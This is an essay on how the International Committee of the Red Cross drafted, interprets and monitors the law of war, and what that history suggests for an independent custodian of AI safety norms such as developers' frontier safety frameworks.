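# Lessons from the Red Cross for independent custodians of AI safety norms

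## What is the Red Cross, and what would a custodian of AI norms do?

The Red Cross, formally the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (the Movement), is a group of humanitarian organisations that help people in wars, disasters and health emergencies. It has 80 million members and volunteers, according to *About the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC, a private association in Geneva that dates from 1863, is the oldest part of the Movement. It runs relief work in war zones and drafted much of the law that protects the victims of war. It still promotes and interprets that law, and checks whether armies follow it. This legal work makes the ICRC a possible model for a body that would look after safety rules for advanced AI.

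The Red Cross is a group of organisations, though outsiders tend to treat it as one. Most people encounter it through a National Society, such as the British or the American Red Cross. Each of the 191 National Societies works mainly in its own country as an "auxiliary" to the public authorities, meaning it supports the government's humanitarian work but keeps an independent status under national law. Their umbrella body, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes itself as a membership organisation made up of these societies and a secretariat (IFRC, 2026).

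The ICRC works in armed conflict and does not run the rest of the Movement. It took on this work partly because, by its own account, the National Societies of countries at war looked too close to their own governments and asked it to send neutral staff. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), its members are 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, not states or National Societies, and the sitting members choose new ones. The ICRC decides whether to recognise new National Societies and coordinates the Movement's international relief in wars. Otherwise, each part of the Movement remains independent within the Movement's common statutes.

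### The law of war in outline

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. A separate body of law, which includes the UN Charter, governs whether a state may go to war (ICRC, *Frequently asked questions*, 2026). An invading army and the army defending against it therefore have the same duties towards civilians and prisoners.

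Three principles govern the fighting itself. Distinction means that a party may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires a party to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them where possible, and call off the attack if the facts change. The ICRC applies these principles to data centres. A party may not attack a data centre that serves only civilians. If an army runs its AI models there, the building may become a military objective, but the attacker must still weigh the harm to the staff and to everyone whose essential services depend on the servers.

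The best-known rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The First Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers, along with medical and religious personnel. The Second does the same for war at sea and adds the shipwrecked, the Third covers prisoners of war, and the Fourth protects civilians, including those under occupation. According to the ICRC's *The origins of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, the first three grew out of earlier treaties, while the Fourth was wholly new and was added partly because so many civilians died in the Second World War. States expanded the rules with two Additional Protocols in 1977 and agreed a third, on an extra emblem, in 2005. The British Red Cross says 196 countries have ratified the Conventions, which is practically every state.

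Customary law supplements the treaties. States create this unwritten law through what they generally do and accept as legally required. It matters because most of the written rules cover wars between states, while most wars today are fought within them. The three principles on the conduct of fighting are customary law, so they bind rebel groups as well as governments.

### A private guardian for public law

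States made this law, but its guardian, the ICRC, is an association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, the same legal form as an ordinary Swiss club. The 1954 convention on cultural property in wartime has the kind of guardian one would expect, UNESCO, a UN agency that states set up and control. Still, the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a mandate, meaning a task or right that states have formally given to a body. About every four years, it also meets the states party to the Conventions and the rest of the Movement at the International Conference, where governments take part on an equal footing with Red Cross organisations. In *Governing Armed Conflicts*, Bernard and Quintin find only one real parallel to that arrangement, the International Labour Conference, which seats governments with unions and employers.

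Bernard and Quintin also explain the oddity. The states that make the law of war also fight the wars, and their rivalries keep them from building a common system that would apply the rules predictably to everyone, so a neutral body has to fill the gap. This seems to explain why a neutral body is needed, but not why the job fell to a committee of Swiss citizens. They attribute that to the backing of states (Switzerland above all), the ICRC's legal expertise and its presence in the field.

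The fullest description of the guardian's job is *The International Committee of the Red Cross as guardian of international humanitarian law* (1996), by Yves Sandoz of the ICRC. Sandoz sorted the work into six functions, though he admitted that the classification was rough and that the functions overlap. As an insider's account, the paper is better evidence of what the ICRC tries to do than of how well it does it.

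Four of the functions concern the rules themselves. Sandoz uses "monitoring" to mean checking whether the rules still fit the realities of war. For example, Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention requires states to release prisoners of war and send them home without delay once active hostilities end, with no exception for prisoners who would be in danger there. Sandoz thought the article could do with a few "ifs" and "buts", but he opposed a general revision of the Conventions because some states might use it to back out of obligations they had already accepted.

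The "catalyst" function is getting experts to work on an unsettled problem. When UN troops began taking on missions that fell between peacekeeping and peace enforcement, as in the former Yugoslavia, some people thought it almost an insult to suggest that international humanitarian law could bind them. The ICRC brought together lawyers, UN officials and officers who had led such missions, then drafted guidelines for UN forces.

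"Promotion" covers persuading states to ratify treaties, pass the national laws that the treaties require, and train their soldiers. Much of this is office work. A treaty may be stuck only because an understaffed civil service has not reached it, and the delegate then has to get an official to start work on it.

As "guardian angel", the ICRC defends IHL against other treaties that might undercut it. During the drafting of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the proposed text on children in war gave them less protection than the Geneva Conventions did. Government delegates and the ICRC had to fix the text and add a clause preserving the existing rules.

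The last two functions deal with conduct. Sandoz called "direct action" by far the most important. The standard example is visiting prisoners to check that their conditions are acceptable and that they can communicate with their families. As "watchdog", the ICRC raises the alarm over serious violations, normally with the parties to the conflict first and with other states only if that fails. Sandoz wrote that it can act within twenty-four hours in a case of unlawful shelling.

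Sandoz uses "monitoring" in an unusual and easily misleading way, to mean reviewing the norm itself. In another description of its work, the ICRC uses the word in the ordinary way, to mean finding out whether the parties respect the law and reporting violations to the authorities. From here on, "monitoring" means checking whether those bound by a norm follow it. AI norms would also need a lot of review because the models change so fast, but reviewing a norm doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

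### Defining, interpreting, monitoring, enforcing

A custodian of norms, whether the ICRC or a counterpart for AI, helps to define the norms, interprets them and monitors compliance. Enforcement, which means punishing or preventing breaches, is a separate task. Discussions of "oversight" often conflate these four tasks, and it helps to distinguish them using a single rule as an example.

Only states can adopt a treaty, so it was up to them to define the ban on attacking civilians. The ICRC prepares drafts, which diplomatic conferences then discuss and change. The ICRC also interprets the ban in hard cases. In its view, an army may not target a finance minister who has no military status or command function, because such officials are civilians. Nor may it target a business whose only contribution to the war effort is financial. The ICRC sets out such readings at length in its Commentaries,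 which, according to its *The Geneva Conventions and their Commentaries*, are meant to explain the law as people currently interpret it.

Monitoring means finding out what a particular army did in a particular town. ICRC delegates collect what they see and hear in the field and take it to the responsible authorities, usually in confidence. States and courts handle enforcement; the ICRC cannot arrest or punish anyone. The ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026) restates that states must investigate war crimes. For the worst violations, called "grave breaches", states must try or extradite the suspects whatever their nationality.

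An AI safety norm is a rule, binding or voluntary, on what developers of advanced AI must or must not do to prevent serious harm. Some of the most specific norms are promises by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

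OpenAI defined this norm and can redefine it. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it would change the framework. Its competitor Anthropic (2023) has gone through eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. Frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign, and Sandoz would have counted it among a guardian's duties. But when the ICRC concludes that a rule of war is out of date, it has to convince states, whereas a developer can amend a voluntary promise without any outsider's consent.

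Companies also interpret their own rules, and much depends on how they read the word "sufficiently". At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A developer can interpret its own rule strictly, even when that delays its work. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards. Weeks earlier, with only preliminary evidence about Astra and after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of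 that kind on hold. It is harder for an outsider to judge a company's decision to place a model just below the threshold.

Developers now get some outside help with monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Such groups are called third-party evaluators because they test a developer's models or examine its safety practices without being part of it. Much of what the public learns still comes from the developers. GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic had begun to publish, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

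Enforcement depends on how far a promise overlaps with a legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) links parts of the company's approach to a California transparency law and to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and a government may be able to enforce those parts. The document also says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI failed to follow one of those, the penalty would presumably be embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of some staff and customers.

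### What "credible" means

Could an independent non-state body credibly define, interpret and monitor safety norms for advanced AI while leaving enforcement to governments? Proposals for new institutions have allowed for such a body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance. It might be part of the UN, or a separate intergovernmental or non-governmental organisation.

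A custodian of AI norms would be easier to set up than to make credible. It would need to be accepted by those the norms bind, competent to judge their work, and able to reach findings they dislike.

Acceptance means that developers and governments give the custodian access and feel obliged to respond to its interpretations, even if they dislike it. Bernard and Quintin see evidence of the ICRC's authority when courts, states and armed forces adopt its interpretations as the reference. They also see it when states object furiously, since they think nobody would bother to attack an irrelevant organisation. Objections are weaker evidence, because they show only that a state was paying attention.

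The ICRC's competence rests on legal skill and long experience of war. An AI custodian would need people who can test a frontier model and understand the results, and enough access to the model for the tests to be informative.

The requirement of unwelcome findings guards against capture, in which a body's judgement shifts in favour of those it checks or those who fund or host it. If a body never upsets anybody, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers are careful or the body has been captured. It is not clear that the ICRC is safe from capture. Sandoz described it as an organisation over which governments "have no hold", but its own Statutes list government contributions among its principal assets.

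None of this would guarantee good behaviour. As Sandoz put it, "A guardian is not a guarantor", and armies still attack civilians, although practically every state has accepted rules against it. A custodian that reports unwelcome findings also risks losing acceptance, because the parties it criticises control its access. The ICRC therefore makes most of its criticism in private. This has kept prisons and battlefields open to its delegates, but it also led to the main charge against its conduct in the Second World War, that it failed to speak out.

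## How did a private committee come to draft the laws of war?

The ICRC began drafting treaties before any treaty mentioned it. It wrote the text behind the first Geneva Convention, of August 1864, when it was a five-man committee of a local charity. For most of the main treaties since, the Swiss government has called other governments together to negotiate over an ICRC draft.

### Five Genevans and the Convention of 1864

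Henry Dunant was a Geneva businessman who travelled to northern Italy in June 1859, hoping that Napoleon III would rescue his indebted company in Algeria. He arrived near Solferino on the day the French and Piedmontese armies fought the Austrians there. The battle left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. *Birth of an idea* (Bugnion, 2012), a history by a former ICRC director, reports that the French army had one doctor for every thousand men and four vets for every thousand horses. Dunant spent three days nursing the wounded and later wrote *A Memory of Solferino* (1862).

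The book proposed that countries form relief societies in peacetime, so that trained volunteers could care for the wounded in war. It also proposed that governments agree on a binding convention to protect that work.

Dunant had no plan for carrying out either idea. Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired the Geneva Public Welfare Society, supplied one. In December 1862 the Society turned the project down as too big for a local charity. A month later Moynier asked it only to name a few people to write a paper for a welfare congress in Berlin. The Society agreed, since this seemed to commit it to very little. It chose Moynier, Dunant, the doctors Louis Appia and Théodore Maunoir, and General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, who had led the federal army in Switzerland's civil war. At their first meeting, on 17 February 1863, the five declared themselves a permanent international committee, though nobody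 had asked them to.

When the Berlin congress fell through, the committee called its own conference in Geneva for October. Its draft covered the relief societies but left out legal protection for medical staff. Dunant, by then in Berlin, had a circular printed in the committee's name that put protection on the agenda anyway, and he promoted the idea at several German courts on his way home. Moynier told him, "We thought you were asking the impossible."

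The committee had misjudged the governments. Fourteen of them sent delegates, with instructions to listen and report back. Some delegates were hostile to the relief societies. The French wanted no civilians on the battlefield and thought mules would be more useful. But when the Dutch army doctor Johan-Christian Basting learned that Moynier meant to skip the Berlin proposals, he replied that the committee had not understood why the delegates had come. Army doctors knew how many medical staff died in battle, and that these deaths helped neither side. The conference adopted ten resolutions on relief societies. It did not think it had the power to make medical services neutral, so it recommended that governments do so.

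Only diplomats with authority to sign could turn a recommendation into a treaty, and the committee did not feel entitled to summon them. Dunant wanted France, the strongest power on the Continent, to act as sponsor, while Dufour and Moynier preferred Switzerland. The French Foreign Ministry replied that, by diplomatic custom, the host country should send the invitations, and promised its support. The future Napoleon III had once been one of Dufour's officer cadets, and Bugnion thinks this probably explains why the emperor backed the plan against the wishes of his army. On 6 June 1864 the Swiss government wrote to every government in Europe and to the United States, Brazil and Mexico, enclosing a draft by Moynier and Dufour.

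Switzerland also named the draft's writers, Dufour and Moynier, as its delegates. Dufour chaired the conference, and Moynier explained the articles to the representatives of sixteen states. The other three committee members could attend but not speak. Bernard and Quintin write that the conference adopted the draft without major alterations, which is fair, though the one real dispute concerned the committee's founding idea of volunteer nurses. The French delegates said they had no authority to sign a convention that mentioned them. The final text left them out, on the understanding that volunteers under military discipline counted as army medical staff. Delegates signed the Convention on 22 August 1864, less than two years after Dunant's book came out.

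The committee had expected to dissolve at this point. It carried on largely because the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 cut the post between the two sides, and their relief societies needed somebody neutral to pass on messages.

### The procedure that produced the 1949 Conventions

States led the conferences on the laws of war in Brussels and The Hague in the late nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the Swiss government and the ICRC together convened every conference that revised the core treaties, as the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla notes in *From treaty to custom*. By then the improvised steps of 1863 and 1864 had become a procedure. Readers can follow that procedure for the four Conventions of 1949 in the ICRC's list of drafting documents.

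| Stage | What happened | Who controlled the text |
|---|---|---|
| Field experience | In February 1945 the ICRC asked governments and National Societies for evidence from the war | The ICRC |
| Expert meetings | From 1945 to 1947 doctors, National Societies and government experts discussed the problems in Geneva | The ICRC, with governments advising |
| Draft | ICRC lawyers wrote the draft conventions | The ICRC |
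| International Conference | In August 1948 governments and Red Cross bodies debated and endorsed the drafts in Stockholm | Governments and the Movement together |
| Diplomatic conference | From April to August 1949 governments negotiated the final text in Geneva | Governments |
| Signature and ratification | Each government decided whether to accept the result | Each government for itself |

Some of the early meetings drew on very specialised knowledge that few foreign ministries would have had on hand. In September 1945 the ICRC brought together neutral doctors from the wartime commissions that decided which sick and wounded prisoners could go home. A 1947 meeting dealt with the religious and intellectual needs of prisoners and internees.

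National Societies also tried to shape the text. At a meeting in September 1947, the Red Cross societies of Denmark and Greece, which Germany had occupied, each presented a rival draft of the convention on civilians. *The Geneva Conventions at 75* (Policinski, 2024), an article by an ICRC legal adviser, explains that these drafts put more weight on getting food to people under occupation. The meeting adopted neither and left the ICRC to work them into its own draft.

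The ICRC lost control of the text at Stockholm. After the conference there endorsed its own version of the drafts, the ICRC circulated "remarks and proposals" on them, as did Britain, the Netherlands, Finland, Italy and Greece. Bugnion's *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* reports that ICRC experts attended every meeting of the diplomatic conference as advisers. They had no vote. The commission on civilians met 51 times, far more often than the commissions on the wounded and on prisoners. Jean Pictet, who led the ICRC's drafting, took a direct part only in the talks on the First and Second Conventions, so he could do little there for the new convention on civilians.

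Governments adopted the four Conventions on 12 August 1949. Even then, the British and American governments seriously considered staying out of the convention on civilians, mainly because it limited what an occupying army could do. Britain did not ratify until 1957.

### What governments kept out

Some of the most important cuts came before governments saw a draft. Pictet wanted new rules against indiscriminate bombing, partly because the Nuremberg trials had not addressed it. Max Huber, a former president of the ICRC, feared that this would provoke Britain and the United States, and senior colleagues had the subject taken off the drafting agenda. The historian Boyd van Dijk (2022) attributes their advice to heavy pressure from those two powers. The Swiss government, whose convening power had helped the ICRC in 1864, also limited what the diplomatic conference could discuss. It promised not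 to raise legal questions that Britain and the United States considered political, so that they would not walk out.

The ICRC also dropped a proposal to protect people persecuted by their own government, as German Jews had been. Huber argued that the ICRC could succeed only where there was reciprocity. A state treats enemy prisoners decently hoping the enemy will do the same, but it gets nothing comparable in return for sparing its own citizens. Van Dijk's *Preparing for War* (2022) adds that Holocaust survivors had made the proposal, and that the ICRC frustrated attempts to revive it.

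The hardest bargaining at the conference was over civil wars and occupation. Drafters had at first agreed to extend the law to a wide range of conflicts, but for civil wars governments settled on a single short article. This article, common Article 3, appears in all four Conventions and sets a minimum of humane treatment. The French, who had just lived under occupation, accepted a clause that let a state withhold protections on security grounds. Proposals to include an explicit ban on "mental torture" and a reference to stateless people in the convention on civilians failed.

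The ICRC had its own reasons to avoid a breakdown in the negotiations. Critics were attacking it for having done too little for Jewish civilians and Soviet prisoners during the war, and Bugnion credits the success of 1949 with transforming its standing. Pictet defended the ICRC's caution as realism and warned that nothing was more dangerous than "unbridled humanitarianism". He may have been right about the politics. His team considered giving up the separate convention on civilians at several points to keep the great powers in the negotiations, so asking for more could have lost them the treaty. But the ICRC's need for a success also made it a poor judge of when to stop compromising.

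### Two drafts that went nowhere

A convention on civilians could have existed before the Second World War. In 1929 a diplomatic conference recommended studying the subject, and in 1934 the ICRC presented a draft at the International Conference in Tokyo. The draft covered civilians of enemy nationality living in a warring state or in territory it occupied. The ICRC pressed for a diplomatic conference, and the Tokyo meeting told it to get the treaty adopted as quickly as possible. Little progress had been made by 1938, when another International Conference, in London, repeated the call. In June 1939 Switzerland announced a diplomatic conference for early 1940, but Germany invaded Poland in September, before the conference could meet.

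The war explains only the end of this delay, since governments had the draft for five years before it began. The ICRC did persuade several of the warring states to apply the 1929 rules on prisoners of war to many interned civilians, though this fell well short of a treaty. The Tokyo draft also had a large gap. It covered civilians of enemy nationality, so it would not have protected German Jews in Germany.

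After 1949 the ICRC returned to the subject it had set aside, with Draft Rules in 1956 on the dangers that fighting itself poses to civilians, including bombing. The rules would also have required armies to map their minefields and hand over the maps once the fighting ended. In 1957 the International Conference in New Delhi encouraged the ICRC to send the text to governments. Governments did not act on it, according to *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution* (Dörmann and Maresca, 2004). The usual explanation is that the draft would have banned weapons whose harmful effects, including radioactive ones, could escape the user's control, and the major powers were building their defences around nuclear weapons.

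Rules on bombing came only with the Additional Protocols of 1977, nearly thirty years after the ICRC took the subject off its agenda. The Protocols forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. By 1977 the UN General Assembly had taken up the issue, and Sandoz says the bombing in Vietnam and in the Second World War prompted the new rules.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have also banned a weapon before any army used it in war. Delegates first discussed battlefield lasers informally at the International Conference of 1986. As the technology advanced, the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and published the results. The 1980 treaty on conventional weapons provided for periodic revision, so the 1995 review gave the ICRC a forum for the case it had prepared. Governments added a protocol against the use and transfer of lasers that permanently blind people.

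Sandoz called the ICRC's work decisive, but it probably also helped a great deal that the ban on blinding lasers was narrow and no army yet depended on them. The ban is the closest precedent here for a rule on a technology still in development, though a laser built to blind people is much easier to define than a dangerous AI model.

By contrast, armies had used landmines for decades, and the restrictions in the 1980 treaty had not stopped civilian casualties from rising sharply later that decade. The ICRC, whose surgeons were treating the victims, brought together soldiers, manufacturers, doctors and campaigners at Montreux in 1993 and then wrote a background paper for the review of the treaty. About forty governments favoured a total ban, but the review ended in 1996 with only tighter restrictions, some of which states could delay for up to nine years.

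Canada then started separate talks. In October 1996 it invited governments and organisations that already supported a ban to Ottawa, and challenged all states to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Ninety-one countries negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, in less than three weeks, and 123 signed in December. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and several states that joined have since withdrawn.

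The ICRC took part as an observer, commented on drafts, and supplied legal advice and medical evidence, but it did not control the text at any stage. It also ran its first public campaign for a change in the law, alongside the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups. The ICRC's campaign had twelve print advertisements and four television commercials in donated space. A study it commissioned on whether mines were militarily useful seems to have had more influence within armies. Dörmann and Maresca, ICRC lawyers who took part in the negotiations, say the study was particularly effective in making officers reconsider the weapon.

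The ICRC welcomed provisions for monitoring the treaty, but it did not want disputes about verification to delay a clear ban. A custodian of AI norms might face a similar choice.

### Why did governments agree?

The political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that the ICRC's founders persuaded governments to care about protecting wounded soldiers on both sides, which governments had not seen as an interest of theirs. The events of 1864 only partly fit this account. Dunant's book and his tour of the German courts did change minds. But the committee itself nearly kept legal protection off the agenda, and a government delegate, an army doctor, insisted on discussing it. Persuasion seems to have worked best where somebody inside the government already wanted the rule.

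Mantilla's book, *Lawmaking Under Pressure*, puts more weight on social pressure. Crawford (2021), in *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium*, starts from the puzzle behind Mantilla's argument, which is that sovereign states have little or no inherent interest in rules that constrain how they fight rebels at home. Mantilla's best evidence is common Article 3, which socialist and Latin American states pushed Britain, France and other sceptics into accepting. The Soviet Union did not intend to apply the rule inside its own empire, so moral conversion is a poor explanation of its vote. Hans Blix, who led the Swedish team at the Geneva negotiations of the 1970s, endorsed the book for showing how much social pressure changed governments' positions on internal conflicts. His endorsement is useful support because he was a participant, although it concerns a later round of talks.

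Van Dijk looks at what each government hoped to gain. American officials feared that limits on bombing would weaken them in the Cold War, which is largely why the Soviet delegation wanted those limits. France sought rights for resistance fighters while it was fighting an insurgency in Indochina. These interests explain positions that horror at the Second World War cannot, such as Britain's tolerance of indiscriminate bombing so soon after the Blitz. But van Dijk does not explain the treaties by power alone. All the delegations had to answer to public expectations, and smaller states sometimes forced larger ones to accept rules they disliked.

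These explanations overlap, since a government that fears looking callous has an interest in voting yes. Van Dijk's account is the most convincing on the gaps in the 1949 text, because the archives show which governments objected to what. It is weaker on why there was a draft on civilians for them to cut down. The explanation for that lies in the ICRC's own work on the subject, which began before the 1934 Tokyo conference.

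### When a draft became law

In every successful case, a government or a forum that governments had already set up took over the text from the ICRC. Switzerland did this for the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Protocols, the review conference of the 1980 treaty did it for lasers, and Canada did it for landmines. A resolution of the International Conference was not enough to turn the drafts of 1934 and 1956 into treaties.

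How much a rule would constrain the strongest states also mattered. Sparing army doctors and giving up a laser weapon that nobody had used hardly constrained them, but limits on bombing and nuclear weapons would have constrained them much more. Supporters of the landmine treaty went ahead without the states that objected, so the treaty does not bind some of the largest armies.

Timing also mattered. Recent wars made governments readier to negotiate, and the ICRC's persistence meant they had a draft to work from. The convention on civilians came fifteen years after the Tokyo draft, which suggests that a draft that fails at first may still lead to a treaty. But civilians lived through the war in between without the convention's protection.

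Making new law this way has been much harder since 1977. In the negotiations that ended that year, newly independent states used their votes to extend the law to wars against colonial rule, which major Western governments resented. The American delegation's report called the whole exercise "more of a hazard than an opportunity". The ICRC was disappointed that the new rules on civil wars applied to so few of them. States have added only the emblem protocol since then, and the ICRC has turned to interpreting the existing rules, including through a large study of customary law.

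## Where does the Red Cross get its authority?

The treaties that the ICRC helped to draft gave it tasks and the legal rights to help it carry them out. Those rights are only one source of its authority. Governments and armies also listen to the ICRC because it knows the law and the battlefield, because both sides in a war need its services, and because it refuses to take sides. It began building its expertise, usefulness and reputation for neutrality long before states gave it any rights.

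### The legal mandate

The ICRC's rights are strongest in wars between states. Article 126 of the *Geneva Convention (III) relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949) lets its delegates go anywhere that prisoners of war may be. A government may stop the visits only for imperative military necessity, and only as an exceptional and temporary measure. The Fourth Convention provides similar access to interned civilians. *Tools to do the job* (Debuf, 2016), a study by an ICRC legal adviser, lists forty articles of the four Conventions that mention the ICRC. The ICRC can also stand in for a "Protecting Power", a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in enemy territory.

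In civil wars, the ICRC has only a right to offer its help, which the government may refuse. Common Article 3, reproduced in the ICRC's commentary *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), provides that an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC "may offer its services". A government risks little by accepting, since under the same article this does not change the legal status of the parties, so it can let delegates deal with rebels without recognising the rebels. The words "such as" mean that other impartial humanitarian bodies may also offer their services.

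The Conventions do not cover riots and political unrest that fall short of armed conflict, so in those situations the ICRC relies on Article 5 of the *Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (1986). The International Conference, where each state and each Red Cross body has one vote, adopted these Statutes by consensus. They are probably not a treaty, but Debuf argues that they still matter in law because every state party to the Conventions belongs to the Conference that adopted them.

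Article 5 defines the ICRC's tasks narrowly. The ICRC is "to work for the faithful application" of IHL, so it may remind an army of its duties but not give it orders. It is "to take cognizance of any complaints" about breaches, so it receives and notes them, but the article does not give it a court's power to summon witnesses or deliver a verdict. It is also "to prepare any development" of the law, so it may draft changes, but states decide whether to adopt them.

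Under the broadest phrase in Article 5, the ICRC "may take any humanitarian initiative" that fits its role as a neutral and independent intermediary. Lawyers call this the right of initiative, and it lets the ICRC offer help that nobody has requested. The Statutes also provide that implementing them does not affect state sovereignty, so a government can refuse such an offer too.

States can give the ICRC new tasks through the International Conference, but they cannot use the Conference to reorganise the ICRC. The Movement's Statutes bar the Conference from changing the ICRC's own statutes or taking decisions that contradict them. Only the Assembly, made up of the ICRC's members, can amend the ICRC's statutes, and it needs a two-thirds majority to do so.

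### A private body with diplomatic protections

Although the ICRC is a private association, the functions treaties assign it give it international legal personality. Unlike an ordinary charity, it can therefore hold rights under international law and make agreements with states in its own name.

The ICRC uses this capacity to negotiate headquarters agreements with the countries where it works. Debuf counted 95 in 2015. In the ICRC's *Status update*, its chief legal officer, Knut Dörmann, reported that 106 states granted it privileges and immunities, mostly through such agreements. These agreements typically protect its offices and files from searches and excuse its staff from testifying in court, an exemption that an international tribunal has also recognised. Some countries make any contact with an armed group a crime, and immunity lets a delegate there negotiate with a rebel commander without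 risking prosecution.

The ICRC at first had consultative status at the United Nations, which is open to any suitable non-governmental organisation. In 1990 the General Assembly made it an observer, which lets it attend sessions of the Assembly and the Security Council. The resolution had 138 sponsors. Italy, India and the United States each insisted that it set no precedent for other private organisations, because no other had a mandate like the ICRC's. But the IFRC became an observer in 1994, and the International Olympic Committee, which has no role in the Geneva Conventions, became one in 2009.

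National lawmakers have taken more care to limit the exception to the ICRC. When Australia gave the ICRC privileges in 2013, it wrote a separate section into its law instead of widening the definition of an international organisation, so that no other body would qualify by accident. A French Senate report on a similar law made the same point. Another private body therefore could not expect equal treatment just by citing the ICRC.

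### Expertise

The authority of the ICRC's opinion on what the law requires in a prison depends largely on its expertise. A right to enter the prison does not oblige anyone to accept that opinion. Milanovic and Sivakumaran (2022), in *Assessing the authority of the ICRC customary IHL study*, compare authority based on expertise to that of an electrician, whose advice the owner of a broken refrigerator trusts without being able to check it.

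The two lawyers distinguish this deference from persuasion, in which a judge examines the ICRC's evidence for a rule and agrees with it. A deferring judge cites the ICRC without examining the evidence. Each citation makes the next judge more comfortable citing the ICRC, so deference grows.

When the ICRC published its study of customary law in 2005, it printed the rules alongside supporting evidence of what states do. Milanovic and Sivakumaran think the rules would have carried much less weight without this evidence, even if few people ever read it. An expert body gains trust by letting others check its work, even if no one does.

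Much of the ICRC's expertise comes from field work. Sandoz, writing for the ICRC, considered the organization particularly well placed to judge whether the rules still fit, because it operates in nearly all armed conflicts. A good law faculty could match the ICRC's legal skill, but it would not have delegates who visit prisons.

### Usefulness to both sides

In most wars, each side holds people the other wants back, or at least wants news of, but neither can easily ask the enemy. The ICRC had carried messages on a small scale in the Franco-Prussian War, and this service grew enormously in the First World War. According to the ICRC, almost ten million people were prisoners or internees during that war. Bernard and Quintin report that the ICRC grew from about a dozen people to a staff of 1,200 within a few months.

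The Central Tracing Agency continues this work by looking for missing people and putting families back in touch. The agency now has a basis in the Conventions and in Article 5, but a government would want a list of its captured soldiers even without a treaty. The ICRC can therefore gain access by being useful where it has no legal right to enter.

It works less well where one side has little to gain, as Huber's argument about reciprocity implies. If the rebels hold no prisoners, the government fighting them has much less reason to let delegates into its own camps.

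A useful body can also lose its role if people think its work is finished. After the First World War, Henry Davison of the American Red Cross, with President Woodrow Wilson's support, promoted a rival League of Red Cross Societies (now the IFRC) to work on health and social problems in peacetime. Many people expected no more wars, so the ICRC looked likely to become, in one historian's phrase, a "museum piece". Bernard and Quintin explain its survival partly by the weak support for the American plan and the unity of the Swiss committee. They also note that hopes of world peace soon faded, so the ICRC was needed again for reasons that had little to do with its own efforts.

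### The price of neutrality

The Movement's principle of neutrality forbids taking sides in hostilities or joining political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. In practice, the ICRC gives up the right to say publicly which side started a war or deserves to win, even when most people think the answer is obvious. The rule also applies to governments at the International Conference, where the Movement's Statutes require the chair to keep speakers out of such controversies.

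In exchange for staying neutral, the ICRC can talk to everyone. It can still tell an army that it is mistreating prisoners, because that implies nothing about who began the war. The ICRC insists that neutrality does not mean indifference to suffering, and says that it gains people's trust through "continuity and predictability". A commander has to believe that the delegates will behave next year as they did last year. A new organisation's declaration of neutrality would be less convincing, because the organisation would have no past conduct to support it.

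Neutrality also supports the legal mandate. Common Article 3 refers to an impartial body, and Article 5 ties the right of initiative to the ICRC's role as a neutral intermediary. If the ICRC campaigned for one side, it would lose goodwill and give governments a legal argument for refusing its offers.

By staying silent about aggression, the Red Cross gives the victim less support than it could, and some people will find that too great a sacrifice. But very few organisations can visit prisoners on both sides, and others can condemn the aggressor.

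### Delegated and self-made authority

Sivakumaran (2017), in *Beyond states and non-state actors*, classes the ICRC as a "state-empowered entity", a body that states have empowered to help make and shape international law. The paper proposes this as a third category alongside the two that international lawyers usually use, states, which make the law, and non-state actors, which do not. The ICRC fits badly into either of those. The paper's other examples are the UN's International Law Commission, which drafts and codifies law, and the UN Human Rights Committee.

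States can control these bodies by setting their mandate, commenting on work in progress, and accepting or rejecting the result. But Sivakumaran argues that states rarely respond, and that other lawyers treat their silence as consent. Influence then passes to the bodies that do the daily work. The ICRC's mandate, which looks modest on paper, can therefore grow in practice as long as governments are not paying attention.

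One large difference within this category is that states elect the members of the two UN bodies, while the ICRC's members choose their own successors. States gave the ICRC its powers but never gained much control over who runs it.

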